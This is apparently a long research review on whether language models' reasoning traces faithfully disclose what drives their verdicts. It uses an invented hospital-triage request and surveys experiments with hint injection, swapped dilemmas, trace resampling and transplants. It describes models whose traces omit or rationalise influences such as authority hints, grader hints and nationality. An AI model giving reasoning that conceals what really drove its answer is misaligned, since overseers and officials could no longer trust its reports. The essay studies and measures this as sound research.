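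Of five models, OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a clear gap across the whole set of scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson then gave these two up to 512 tokens before acting, either to reason about what was at stake or, in the filler condition, to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. To force an answer, Reblitz-Richardson added the word "Answer:" at the end of each run and measured the probability of the option that broke the scenario's moral norm. Compared with the filler, reasoning lowered that probability by 35 percentage points in Llama and 7.7 points in OLMo-3.

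This is fairly good evidence that the content made a difference, at least in these two models. But the filler and the reasoning differed in their instructions as well as their text. Asking a model to consider the stakes signals that they matter, even before it has written anything. With a budget of only 64 tokens, or some 50 words, Llama's probability of breaking the norm was already 20.5 points lower than with the filler, well over half of the full effect. Either a very short argument or the instruction itself could have caused this drop.

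Another control tests the effect of a reminder without reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson put one sentence naming the norm at stake before OLMo-3's filler text. That sentence lowered the probability of breaking the norm by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of reasoning, though the interval for this share runs from 18 to 64 per cent. In the triage case, a trace that opens by calling the question one of equal treatment might likewise shift the verdict before it offers any argument. Readers could then attribute the shift to the several thousand words that follow, even though some of them might have no effect.

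### What happens when the reasoning is cut off

Llama finished reasoning within the 512-token budget in 90 per cent of runs, and OLMo-3 in 8 per cent. OLMo-3's result therefore mostly describes answers it had to give before it had finished reasoning, and the interruption could have affected them.

To test whether the interruption itself had an effect, Reblitz-Richardson cut off the filler text in the same way. This raised the probability of breaking the norm by 3.4 points in OLMo-3 but made no detectable difference in Llama. In OLMo-3, interrupted reasoning lowered the probability by 11.2 points relative to interrupted filler, compared with 7.7 points relative to finished filler. Comparing interrupted reasoning with a finished text therefore underestimates the effect of reasoning in OLMo-3, and could overestimate it in another model.

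This control removes the effect of the interruption, but it doesn't show how the model would have finished its argument. Reblitz-Richardson let OLMo-3 continue to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, and its choice matched the forced answer at 512 tokens in 12. Three of the four that changed involved harm to someone who wasn't present, and the changes went in both directions. Sixteen scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a forced answer can differ from the one a model would reach with more tokens. For example, a model stopped after listing the benefits of the life-years rule, but before reaching the objections, may well answer yes.

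### Which way the reasoning pushes

Reasoning moved the two models' actions towards their own earlier judgements, but some convergence is to be expected because those judgements also came after free reasoning. Reasoning also lowered norm-breaking by about the same proportion when Reblitz-Richardson removed the incentive. In OLMo-3, norm-breaking after reasoning was 72 per cent of its level with filler when the incentive was present and 73 per cent when it was absent. In Llama, the figures were 30 and 32 per cent. Reasoning seems to have reduced norm-breaking in general, with no clear sign that it did so by identifying the incentive and discounting it.

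In most of the scenarios, the option that followed the norm was also the less harmful one. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude and GPT write more scenarios in which following the norm was the more harmful option, and kept the 264 that two AI raters confirmed. In these, following a written approval procedure would let a loss fall on an absent third party, and openly departing from it would prevent the loss. Reasoning still made OLMo-3 and Llama less likely to depart from the procedure. With reasoning, OLMo-3 more often followed the procedure, and Llama more often contacted the approver, which complied with the procedure but came too late to prevent the loss. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose to depart from the procedure and prevent the loss in 54 per cent of 258 scenarios without reasoning and 25 per cent with it, although the experiment measured its choices slightly differently in the two conditions.

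The wording of a health authority's request could therefore steer a long deliberation. If the authority attaches its current triage protocol, more reasoning might lead the model to follow that protocol more closely, whatever its effects on patients. The result comes from small models given a clear written rule, whereas a contested policy question usually involves several conflicting principles. It is still a reason not to assume that a verdict is more humane because the model thought about it first.

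### More budget, more thinking?

A larger token budget doesn't always lead to longer deliberation. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and recorded how many the models used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting, because the service that relayed the requests converted the limits into an effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 thinking model ignored the limits and often exceeded the smallest one. Reporting only the requested limits would have wrongly suggested that deliberation increased eightfold.

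This experiment used 30 managerial decisions rather than moral dilemmas. Each came in two versions that differed only in something that shouldn't affect the choice, such as an arbitrary number or a description of the same outcomes as gains rather than losses. If deliberation helped a model notice and ignore such features, the difference between its answers to the two versions should have shrunk as its reasoning grew longer. Kraishan found no reliable reduction in any of the four reasoning models. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering slightly reduced the influence of an arbitrary number in all five items that tested for it, though the reduction fell just short of statistical significance. As with the sentence that named the norm, a little targeted text may have an effect that several hundred tokens of general reasoning do not. Deliberation might also fail to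 reduce the influence of the medical director's passing remark, but findings about managerial estimates may not carry over to judgements about who gets a bed.

Longer reasoning may also make a model less consistent between runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors that a model repeats every time from errors that vary between runs. Across tests that included questions on the risks of advanced AI, the varying errors made up a larger share of the total when models reasoned longer. The paper calls this incoherence, meaning disagreement between runs, not contradictions within a trace. Difficulty could again explain part of the pattern, since models reason longer about some questions than others, but the relation also held when length varied naturally within a fixed task and budget. If verdicts on contested questions vary in the same way, three runs per condition will be too few to distinguish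 an effect of long deliberation from chance.

None of these experiments comes near 20,000 tokens of deliberation. The longest average in the five-model comparison was 2,639 tokens, and Kraishan's conclusions extend only to about 3,400. A short search for studies from 2025 and 2026 that gave models more than 10,000 tokens for value-laden questions found none. So it is unknown whether the flip rate would keep rising at that length, level off, or fall as models settled on their first answer.

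### Why an unchanged verdict settles little

Suppose the model's answer on the life-years rule is "no" both with thinking off and after a long trace. The trace might be a rationalisation, but the model might also have started with a leaning against the rule and then tested it. For example, it might have estimated how many life-years the rule would save over the winter, found that the number was small, and kept its answer. A large estimate would have changed the answer to "yes". Comparing answers with thinking on and off can't distinguish this model from one that would have answered "no" whatever the argument. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change what the trace contains, for instance by altering the estimate.

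A yes-or-no count can also miss a change in the model's confidence. If reasoning lowers the probability of "no" from 95 per cent to 60, the majority verdict is still "no". Measuring the probability of each option, as Reblitz-Richardson does, would detect the change.

When the verdict changes and the controls rule out chance, length and the instruction as causes, the trace has influenced the verdict. The trace may still omit what drove the verdict, as the invented trace about unreliable forecasts does. Turning thinking off and on can't show how the director's remark affected the verdict in that example, because the remark is in the request both times.

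## Changing the dilemma and checking what the deliberation mentions

If deleting the medical director's remark from the request changes the verdict, researchers can check whether the trace presents her opinion as a reason. The method works for any feature they can change without altering the rest of the dilemma.

### One change at a time

Suppose the authority adds a sample case to its request. One bed is free. Patient A is more likely to survive intensive care, but patient B would live longer if she survived. A is Danish and B is Moroccan. A researcher asks the model 100 times who should get the bed, then swaps the nationalities, changing nothing else, and asks another 100 times. If the model chooses A in 70 runs when A is Danish and in 50 when A is Moroccan, nationality has probably affected the verdict, and the researcher can check whether the traces mention it.

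Each version needs many runs because verdicts vary between identical runs. With 100 runs per version, a gap of 20 percentage points is almost three times its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance produces. With ten runs per version, the same gap (seven verdicts against five) is less than one standard error, so it is no evidence of an effect.

Even when nationality clearly affects the model's choices, the test doesn't show which runs it affected. The model chooses A about 50 times in 100 when A is Moroccan, so nationality may have made the difference in as few as 20 of the 70 runs. If none of the 70 traces mentions nationality, at least 20 or so have left out something that mattered. But if 20 traces mention it and 50 don't, all 70 could be accurate. The test also doesn't show whether nationality affected the choice directly or through the argument in the trace. Finding that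 out requires changing the trace itself.

The researcher could also list B before A. A patient's place in a list is no reason to give her a bed, so any effect of the order is an error. But the director knows the hospitals, so a model that gives her opinion some weight may be reasoning well. That influence should still appear in the trace, because otherwise the official will take the model's verdict as a second opinion when it is partly the director's own.

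### Hints in exam questions

Researchers developed this test on questions with one correct answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023. They biased the prompts for reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the bias changed models' answers without appearing in the traces. In 2025, Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

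Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured it, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others placed it in an answer key in the question's metadata, described it as the answer the automatic grader expected, or presented it as stolen information. The sixth only moved it to the top of the list of options. Young counted a hint as influential when the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five worded hints.

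| Model | Hint disclosed, by keywords and a panel of models (%) | Hint disclosed, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
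| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

The columns differ mainly because the keyword search counts any trace that mentions the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the trace relied on it. For the professor hint, the keyword search found a mention in 97.3 per cent of traces, but Claude judged that only 53.9 per cent presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A long trace on triage could likewise list the medical director among the people consulted and then give other reasons for the answer.

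The professor hint is the closest to the director's remark, and models disclosed this sort of social pressure least. They disclosed the supposed earlier answer 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.7 per cent for the grader and 79.4 per cent for the stolen information. Young suggests that training may encourage models to discuss rule-breaking openly. On a contested policy question, an undisclosed influence is more likely to be someone's opinion than stolen answers.

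Some of the apparent concealment could be noise. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that switched to the hinted answer for another reason would be counted as hiding the hint's influence. The reordering hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It produced 186 switches in nearly 6,000 runs, compared with 650 for the hint about a supposed earlier answer. Even if 186 of those 650 were accidental and none of their traces mentioned the hint, models would have disclosed it in only about half of the rest.

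DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate, 74.8 per cent, is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. It also depends on whether the judge reads the trace or the final reply. By a keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

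### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for undisclosed influences on answers to ordinary factual questions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs. In one run it correctly argued that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern, which implies a yes to the second question. But it answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, in one case arguing that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents.

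The experiment used 4,834 such pairs, and each of 15 models answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no across similar questions, and its errors matched that leaning. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Reasoning models had much lower rates, at 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 0.14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. When Arcuschin and colleagues drew many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 per cent of the flagged pairs still met the criteria, and the rest may have been flagged by chance.

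A contradiction of this kind is stronger evidence than a trace's failure to mention a hint. No trace can list everything that affected an answer, so a missing influence may be a mere omission. In the river example, the model states rules for judging the question but doesn't keep to them when the names are swapped. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then determine the answer. In that case, each trace could be an accurate record of its own run. They think this is less likely because models sometimes kept the facts fixed for one version and altered them for the other, but they haven't established cause and effect.

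The sample patients could expose the same fault. Suppose the model gives the bed to the Danish patient both times, but the trace prioritises chance of survival when she is A and years of life when she is B. Both priorities are defensible, and neither trace mentions nationality. A reader of both traces can see that the principle changes to suit the patient, but an official who receives only one cannot.

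Reversed yes-or-no questions are harder to use in ethics. "Is rationing by life-years fairer than a lottery?" and "Is a lottery fairer than rationing by life-years?" should both be answered no if the two methods are equally fair. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out pairs where both answers could be the same, which is much easier to do for questions about geography than for questions about justice.

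### Are longer traces less open?

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that traces that didn't mention a hint were longer than those that did. The extra length could accompany the omission without causing it. A trace that cites the professor can stop there, whereas one that reaches the same wrong answer without citing the professor needs another argument. Difficult questions may also lengthen traces and make a model more susceptible to hints.

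Other results show no general link between a trace's length and its faithfulness. Among Young's models, OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and disclosed hints in 56.9 per cent of cases. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest, at 951 tokens, and disclosed them in 84.9 per cent, but Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest disclosure rate with traces almost as short. These comparisons between models don't contradict a difference between traces from the same model. In the study of contradictory answers, the correlation between length and unfaithfulness was practically zero, at 0.009.

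Arcuschin and colleagues also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's token limit from 1,024 to 64,000, and its rate of contradictory pairs rose slightly. With the higher limit, the model wrote more and invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information. This fits Bogdan's finding that reasoning can lead models to give a definite answer when they should say they can't tell. But Arcuschin's result concerns a few factual questions and one model, which may have left most of the higher limit unused.

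### Acting and letting things happen

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, reverse a moral question without needing an agreed answer to it. In their example, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the other, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, a preference for not intervening whatever the outcome. A researcher could test for it with the triage rule by asking whether to adopt the rule, and then whether to cancel it if it were due to take effect tomorrow.

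On average, eight models answered no to both versions in 30 per cent of 218 scenarios, with rates from 6.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Lee and colleagues had selected these scenarios because a model prompted to argue from five ethical theories reached opposite conclusions about them. In random samples from the full pool, the average was about 17 per cent, so the default seems to matter more when the moral question is contested.

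Asking the models to think step by step reduced average omission bias from 30 to 14 per cent. The share of scenarios with consistent verdicts rose only from 63.7 to 71.7 per cent, while the share in which the models answered yes to both versions rose from 6.2 to 14.3 per cent. About half of the reduction therefore came from replacing one inconsistency with the opposite one. When the prompt asked for a tentative answer first and then an argument against it, omission bias rose to 40.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has written "no", the reasoning that follows may rationalise it, though the prompts also differed in other ways. Stating a moral principle before answering would be expected to help if they are right, but the results were mixed. It lowered the average to 20.7 per cent but raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 49 to 90 per cent.

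The presence of a named ethical theory or principle in a step-by-step trace was a poor guide to whether the framing still determined the verdicts. Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had answered no to both versions of a dilemma without reasoning. A theory or principle was named in 38.1 per cent of cases where reasoning made the verdicts consistent, 43.8 per cent where it changed both answers to yes, and 29.9 per cent where both answers stayed no. The audit didn't count references to the default, so it doesn't measure how often the models disclosed that the default had mattered.

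A model may answer no to both versions of a dilemma without being biased towards inaction. In this design, "no" always means declining to intervene, so a habit of answering no would produce the same pattern, and the river example shows that such habits exist. A person may also refuse to intervene in either version because they believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If a model gave this belief as its reason in the trace, it would be disclosing a defensible influence. By contrast, its stated reasons would conflict if it rejected the life-years rule in one trace because the rule discriminates, but kept it in the other because it saves more life.

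### One quarrel told several ways

Everyday moral conflicts, like the health authority's question, have no agreed answer, although much less depends on them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?*, where people describe a dispute and ask who is to blame. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models assigned the blame. Trivial edits, such as an added sentence about the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, while retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent.

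The paper treats the 7.5 per cent as noise because the models' three verdicts on an unedited post disagreed in 8.3 per cent of cases on average. But that rate overstates the noise, because three runs are more likely to disagree with one another than a new run is to differ from their majority. If a model's verdict varies between two options, a new run differs from the majority about a third to two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree, which puts the noise at roughly 3 to 6 per cent. Trivial edits may therefore have had a small real effect, most clearly in GPT-4.1, which changed 7.3 per cent of its verdicts after such edits, although its repeated verdicts disagreed in only 3.9 per cent of cases.

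Point of view can't account for all of the 24.3 per cent either. That figure averages two kinds of rewriting. Third-person retellings changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts. The other rewrites kept the first person but removed the forum's slang, and their prompt used plain labels for blame instead of the forum's own. They changed 21.3 per cent, so most of the effect appeared without a change in point of view. If the same is true of contested policy questions, a health authority could get a different verdict by rewriting a memo as a letter with the same facts.

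Some edits gave the models a reason to change their verdict, such as adding "This isn't the first time", which is evidence about a pattern of behaviour. Other edits are harder to classify. Adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator alone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that a change of verdict here could be a fair response to new evidence or a reaction to the phrasing.

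To test whether deliberation makes a model less sensitive to presentation, researchers gave four reasoning models the same stories and changed only the prompt protocol, meaning where the instructions stood and whether the verdict or the explanation came first. The paper reports an overall flip rate of 19.4 per cent. The average disagreement between two protocols was 15 per cent for o3-mini and 27 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three protocols in 69.2 per cent of cases with extended thinking and 67.8 per cent without, so thinking barely made its verdicts more consistent. Its traces averaged 638 words, far shorter than a 20,000-token deliberation.

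### Performance or a hard case?

Three of these reasoning models expose their traces, 9,831 in all. Another model labelled whether each trace showed re-checking, such as reconsidering a first leaning or making the best case for the other side. Verdicts were less stable when the traces showed re-checking. In scenarios where it appeared under all three protocols, the verdicts agreed across protocols 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent where it appeared under none.

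van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the reasoning of one model, QwQ-32B, performative. On their reading, it goes back and forth with phrases like "but wait" without settling on a consistent moral conclusion. The obvious alternative is that models re-check when a case is hard, and verdicts on hard cases are unstable anyway. The paper itself favours this explanation for re-checking in general. When one model re-checked a scenario, the others did so 85.2 per cent of the time, which suggests that the scenario prompted it.

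What the 85.2 per cent overlap shows depends on how common re-checking was, and the paper gives two rates. The main text gives 45.8 per cent of traces, which would mean the models were re-checking many of the same scenarios. An appendix gives 85.6 per cent, and at that rate the overlap is no more than chance would produce. The case against QwQ-32B has similar problems. The main text describes its rate of re-checking as high, but in the appendix all three models are within one percentage point of each other. The paper also claims that the back-and-forth lengthened QwQ-32B's traces, yet they were the shortest of the three, averaging 353 words. The model did flip more often overall than the other reasoning models, but its verdicts agreed across all three protocols slightly more often than DeepSeek R1's.

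Ratings of the quality of the re-checking are better evidence for the performative reading. Only 14 per cent of QwQ-32B's traces contained re-checking that the labelling model rated as capable of changing the verdict, compared with half of Claude's. QwQ-32B also took a side early in 68 per cent of traces, compared with 51 per cent for Claude. Rationalisation would look like this, but so would a first view that survived a quick check. A fairer test would compare one model's runs with and without re-checking on the same dilemma. If the runs with re-checking were no less stable, the difficulty of the case would explain any link between re-checking and instability across dilemmas.

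On question-answering tasks, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning more often where the model's initial belief was weak. Both explanations could therefore hold at once, since hard dilemmas may produce real reconsideration as well as invented reasons. Either way, if a trace contains many second thoughts about the life-years rule, the official who receives it has good reason to ask the model again before relying on its verdict.

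### Applicants for jobs, loans and university places

Hiring, lending and university admissions, like triage, decide who gets something that not everyone can have. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked models to write to job applicants telling them the outcome, and varied only the first name. In many settings the models favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, but the ranking of the groups changed with the wording of the prompt. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used identical résumés under different names and found that recommendations varied with the applicant's apparent gender.

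These experiments test features that researchers already suspect matter, but a model may also respond to features nobody thought to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) therefore automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Language models propose features of an application that might matter, and the procedure flags any that make a statistically significant difference to the decisions but aren't cited as a justification in the traces. Across seven models and tasks in hiring, lending and admissions, the search found gender, race, religion and ethnicity, which earlier work had identified by hand. It also found influences that nobody had reported in these models, including Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the writing.

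An influence can be fair even if the deliberation doesn't mention it. An employer may have good reason to care about an applicant's English, and a trace that leaves it out is incomplete but doesn't conceal discrimination. A lender would find it harder to defend a decision that depended on how formally an applicant wrote.

Nationality in the triage case could be ambiguous in the same way, if the model treats it as a clue to life expectancy or to the care a patient will receive after leaving hospital. The researcher can check by stating both facts for each patient and swapping the nationalities again. If the effect disappears, the model was probably using nationality to guess these missing facts. If it persists, nationality is affecting who gets the bed for some other reason, and an official won't know this from a deliberation that mentions only survival and life-years.

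## Cutting, replacing and resampling the deliberation

To find out whether nationality affects who gets the bed by changing the argument the model writes, researchers have to intervene on the trace. They can cut the trace short, replace it with another text, or go back to one sentence and have the model write the rest again.

These experiments require a model that treats inserted text as its own reasoning. Researchers can do this with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most of the evidence comes from them. One experiment used moral scenarios, and the others used sums, exam questions, commonsense questions, or requests that a model might refuse.

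### Three interventions

To get forced answers, a researcher saves a complete trace on the life-years rule and divides it into steps, such as paragraphs. She gives the model the authority's request and the first step, tells it to answer at once, and records the probability of "yes". She repeats this, adding one step at a time, until the trace is complete. Suppose the probability of "yes" wavers for six paragraphs, drops to 0.05 in the seventh, and stays there for the remaining thirty. The seventh paragraph is the commitment point, after which the forced answer no longer changes. The later paragraphs may contain objections and replies, but the model would have given the same verdict without them.

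Forcing an answer interrupts the model, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this can affect the verdict. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, avoids this interruption.

In a transplant, the researcher replaces the whole trace with another text. The new text may come from another run of the same model, a run on a different version of the request, or a person. The model then gives its verdict as if it had written the text itself.

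Forced answers can miss a sentence that matters because of what it leads to. Suppose the model writes, "I should check how the rule treats people with lifelong disabilities." This sentence contains no argument, so the forced answer may be the same just before and just after it. But it may lead to the objection that decides the case ten paragraphs later. Resampling can detect this. The researcher deletes the sentence and everything after it, lets the model continue to a verdict 100 times, and compares the verdicts with those from 100 runs that keep the sentence.

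*Thought Branches* (2025) turns this comparison into a number. Let P(v) be the share of runs with verdict v when the sentence stays, and Q(v) the share when something else replaces it. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

importance = Σ Q(v) × ln [Q(v) / P(v)], summed over the possible verdicts.

If the model says yes in 20 of 100 runs with the sentence and 60 of 100 without it, the sentence's importance is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. If the two shares are equal, the importance is zero.

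A model often replaces a deleted sentence with a paraphrase, so *Thought Branches* counts only the runs in which the new sentence differs enough in meaning from the old one. Even then, the same idea may return later in the trace. The paper defines an idea's resilience as the number of deletions needed to keep it out, and adds a second measure of importance for the case where the idea is absent from the entire trace.

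In a long deliberation on triage, a researcher who deleted the disability objection once and saw no change in the verdict might wrongly conclude that it played no part, because the model may have raised it again afterwards. If the objection returns after every deletion, the request may make it almost unavoidable, or the model may already lean towards "no" and keep returning to the most available reason for it. Resilience alone can't separate these two explanations.

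*Thought Anchors* (2025) resampled traces from two small reasoning models on problems with known answers. Sentences that made a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more effect on the outcome than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. Nobody has shown that this carries over to the triage case, but if it does, the choice of which question to examine first may affect the verdict more than any estimate of life-years.

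### How much of an effect runs through the trace

A transplant can also divide the effect of a changed dilemma between the two routes to the verdict. Let x be the original request and x′ the changed one. T(x) is a trace the model writes in response to x, and Y(x′, T(x)) is the verdict it gives after reading x′ followed by that trace, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. E is the average over many runs.

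- Total effect = E[Y(x′, T(x′))] − E[Y(x, T(x))]
- Direct effect = E[Y(x′, T(x))] − E[Y(x, T(x))]
- Indirect effect = E[Y(x′, T(x′))] − E[Y(x′, T(x))]

Changing the request while keeping the old traces gives the direct effect. Then replacing the old traces with new ones, while keeping the changed request, gives the indirect effect. The two add up to the total effect.

In an invented example, the model approves the life-years rule in 70 per cent of runs when the request doesn't mention the regional medical director. When the researcher adds that she opposes the rule, approval falls to 40 per cent. The researcher then gives the model the changed request with traces from the original one, and approval is 65 per cent. The total effect is −0.30 and the direct effect is −0.05, so 0.25 of the 0.30 fall comes from the change in the traces.

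In this kind of experiment, a researcher who samples one verdict per run needs about 700 runs in each condition for the gap between 0.70 and 0.65 to reach two standard errors. With 100 runs, she couldn't tell a small direct effect from none.

The division can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the director's remark lowers approval to 40 per cent even when the model reads the old traces, and the new traces lower it to 40 per cent even without the remark. Suppose also that combining them lowers it no further. The formulas above then assign the entire effect to the direct route, because once the request has changed, changing the traces has no further effect. If the researcher instead starts by putting the new traces under the original request, the entire effect is assigned to the traces. She should therefore run all four combinations of request and trace. This possibility is realistic,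 since Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, review earlier experiments in which answers often depended on both the original input and the trace.

Some changes to a dilemma also make the old trace contradict the new request. For example, if the new request changes the accuracy of doctors' forecasts, the old trace may still give the old figure. If the model uses the old figure, the direct effect will look small, even though the model might have responded strongly to the new figure in an ordinary run.

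Even a clean result with a large indirect effect doesn't prove disclosure. In the example, the new traces might all contain arguments that forecasts of life expectancy are unreliable, with no mention of the director. The researcher would measure the same 0.25 if the director's opposition was openly given as the decisive reason in every trace. To tell these cases apart, she has to read the reasons given in the traces.

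### Expert arguments in place of the model's own

*MOREBENCH* replaced models' reasoning traces with expert arguments on 30 moral dilemmas. It had already used these arguments, each about 500 words long, to test its scoring. Each model first chose between two actions after writing its own trace. It then chose again with an expert's argument for the action it had chosen in its thinking block, and once more with an argument for the other action. The results are averages over five trials.

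| Model | Verdict changed with an opposing argument, % | Verdict changed with an agreeing argument, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3 | 9.6 |

The description of the experiment calls all three models open-weight and lists a Qwen thinking model where the table has GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini isn't open-weight, and *MOREBENCH* notes that OpenAI's GPT models tend to return summaries of their traces, so it is unclear how anyone could have replaced one. The other two rows support the same point without it.

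The agreeing arguments serve as a control. Models rarely changed their verdict when an agreeing argument they hadn't written replaced their own reasoning, so disruption can't explain the effect of the opposing arguments. From this, *MOREBENCH* concludes that traces are likely faithful in its moral scenarios. It also cites as support that models with better-scoring traces tended to write better-scoring final replies, with a correlation of 0.47 when the scores were adjusted for length and 0.21 when they weren't. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and a model could write good arguments in both its trace and its reply even if neither affected its choice.

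The transplants are evidence against one kind of rationalisation. In the invented trace about equal claims, the verdict stayed "no" whatever text was in the thinking block. If most verdicts in *MOREBENCH* had been settled that firmly, the opposing arguments would have changed few of them. But this evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about faithfulness. The experiment didn't test disclosure, and two objections cast doubt on how much it shows about influence.

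### The answer at the end of the text

The first objection is that the models may have followed the experts' conclusions without using their arguments. The instructions asked every expert for a clear recommendation, so each inserted text named an action as well as arguing for it, and a model could have copied the recommendation from the last ten words and ignored the other 490.

Something similar happens in arithmetic. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) examines experiments in which researchers put errors into a finished chain of reasoning to see which steps matter. Many of these experiments use school mathematics problems whose chains end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of such chains lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, the same kind of corruption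 lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the apparent importance of the final steps therefore came from the answer line.

Garcia then gave models chains of correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63 to 100 per cent of cases. A model with 14 billion parameters did so in 30 per cent of cases, and one with 32 billion in about 1 per cent.

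Both of the confirmed models in the moral experiment have far more parameters than that, but the decline with size may not extend to moral questions. A large model can resist a wrong sum because it can redo the calculation and find the error. When two actions are both defensible, a model has no such check and may have little reason to reject a recommendation at the end of a fluent argument. This is an inference, since Garcia limits his main claims to chains that end with an answer line and to models of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

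His results also don't show that the reasoning is useless. When the models wrote their own chains, they committed to an answer early in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, so they seem to have worked towards the answer as they wrote. When they received a finished chain, however, they relied mainly on the answer it stated. If the chains stated no answer, corrupting the early steps, which set out the problem's quantities, lowered accuracy by 77 points. So a model can use the body of a text when there is no conclusion to copy.

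Garcia recommends checking first how well the model does with the question alone, then where the chain states its answer, and then what happens when each part of the chain contains errors. Equivalent checks on the moral transplants would be to delete the experts' recommendations and keep their arguments, or to attach the wrong recommendation, so that 500 words of argument against the life-years rule end with advice to the authority to adopt it. If the verdict then matches the argument, the content has influenced it. But if the verdict matches the attached recommendation, the 80 to 92 per cent in the table mostly measures how often the model follows whatever recommendation it is given.

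Forced answers have the same problem in long deliberations on triage. A trace may contain "so I lean towards no" as early as the second paragraph. Every answer forced after that could just repeat the "no", and the researcher would place the commitment point there even if the model would later have reconsidered.

### Text that the model did not write

The second objection would hold even if the models had followed the experts' arguments closely. In an ordinary run, the same model produces the trace and the leaning, so the two usually agree, and a trace that argues for "no" may never have to override a leaning towards "yes". The transplant creates a conflict that the ordinary run didn't contain, and the verdict follows the text. This shows that text in the thinking block can determine the verdict, but not that the model's own trace did so in the ordinary run.

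Suppose the director's remark makes the model lean early towards "no", and its trace supports that leaning. If a researcher replaces the trace with an argument for the rule and the model says "yes", the original trace counts as having influenced the verdict. But it had only supported a verdict that the remark had already made likely. Inserted text may also have an unusually strong effect, because developers train these models to follow instructions and an expert's recommendation reads much like an instruction.

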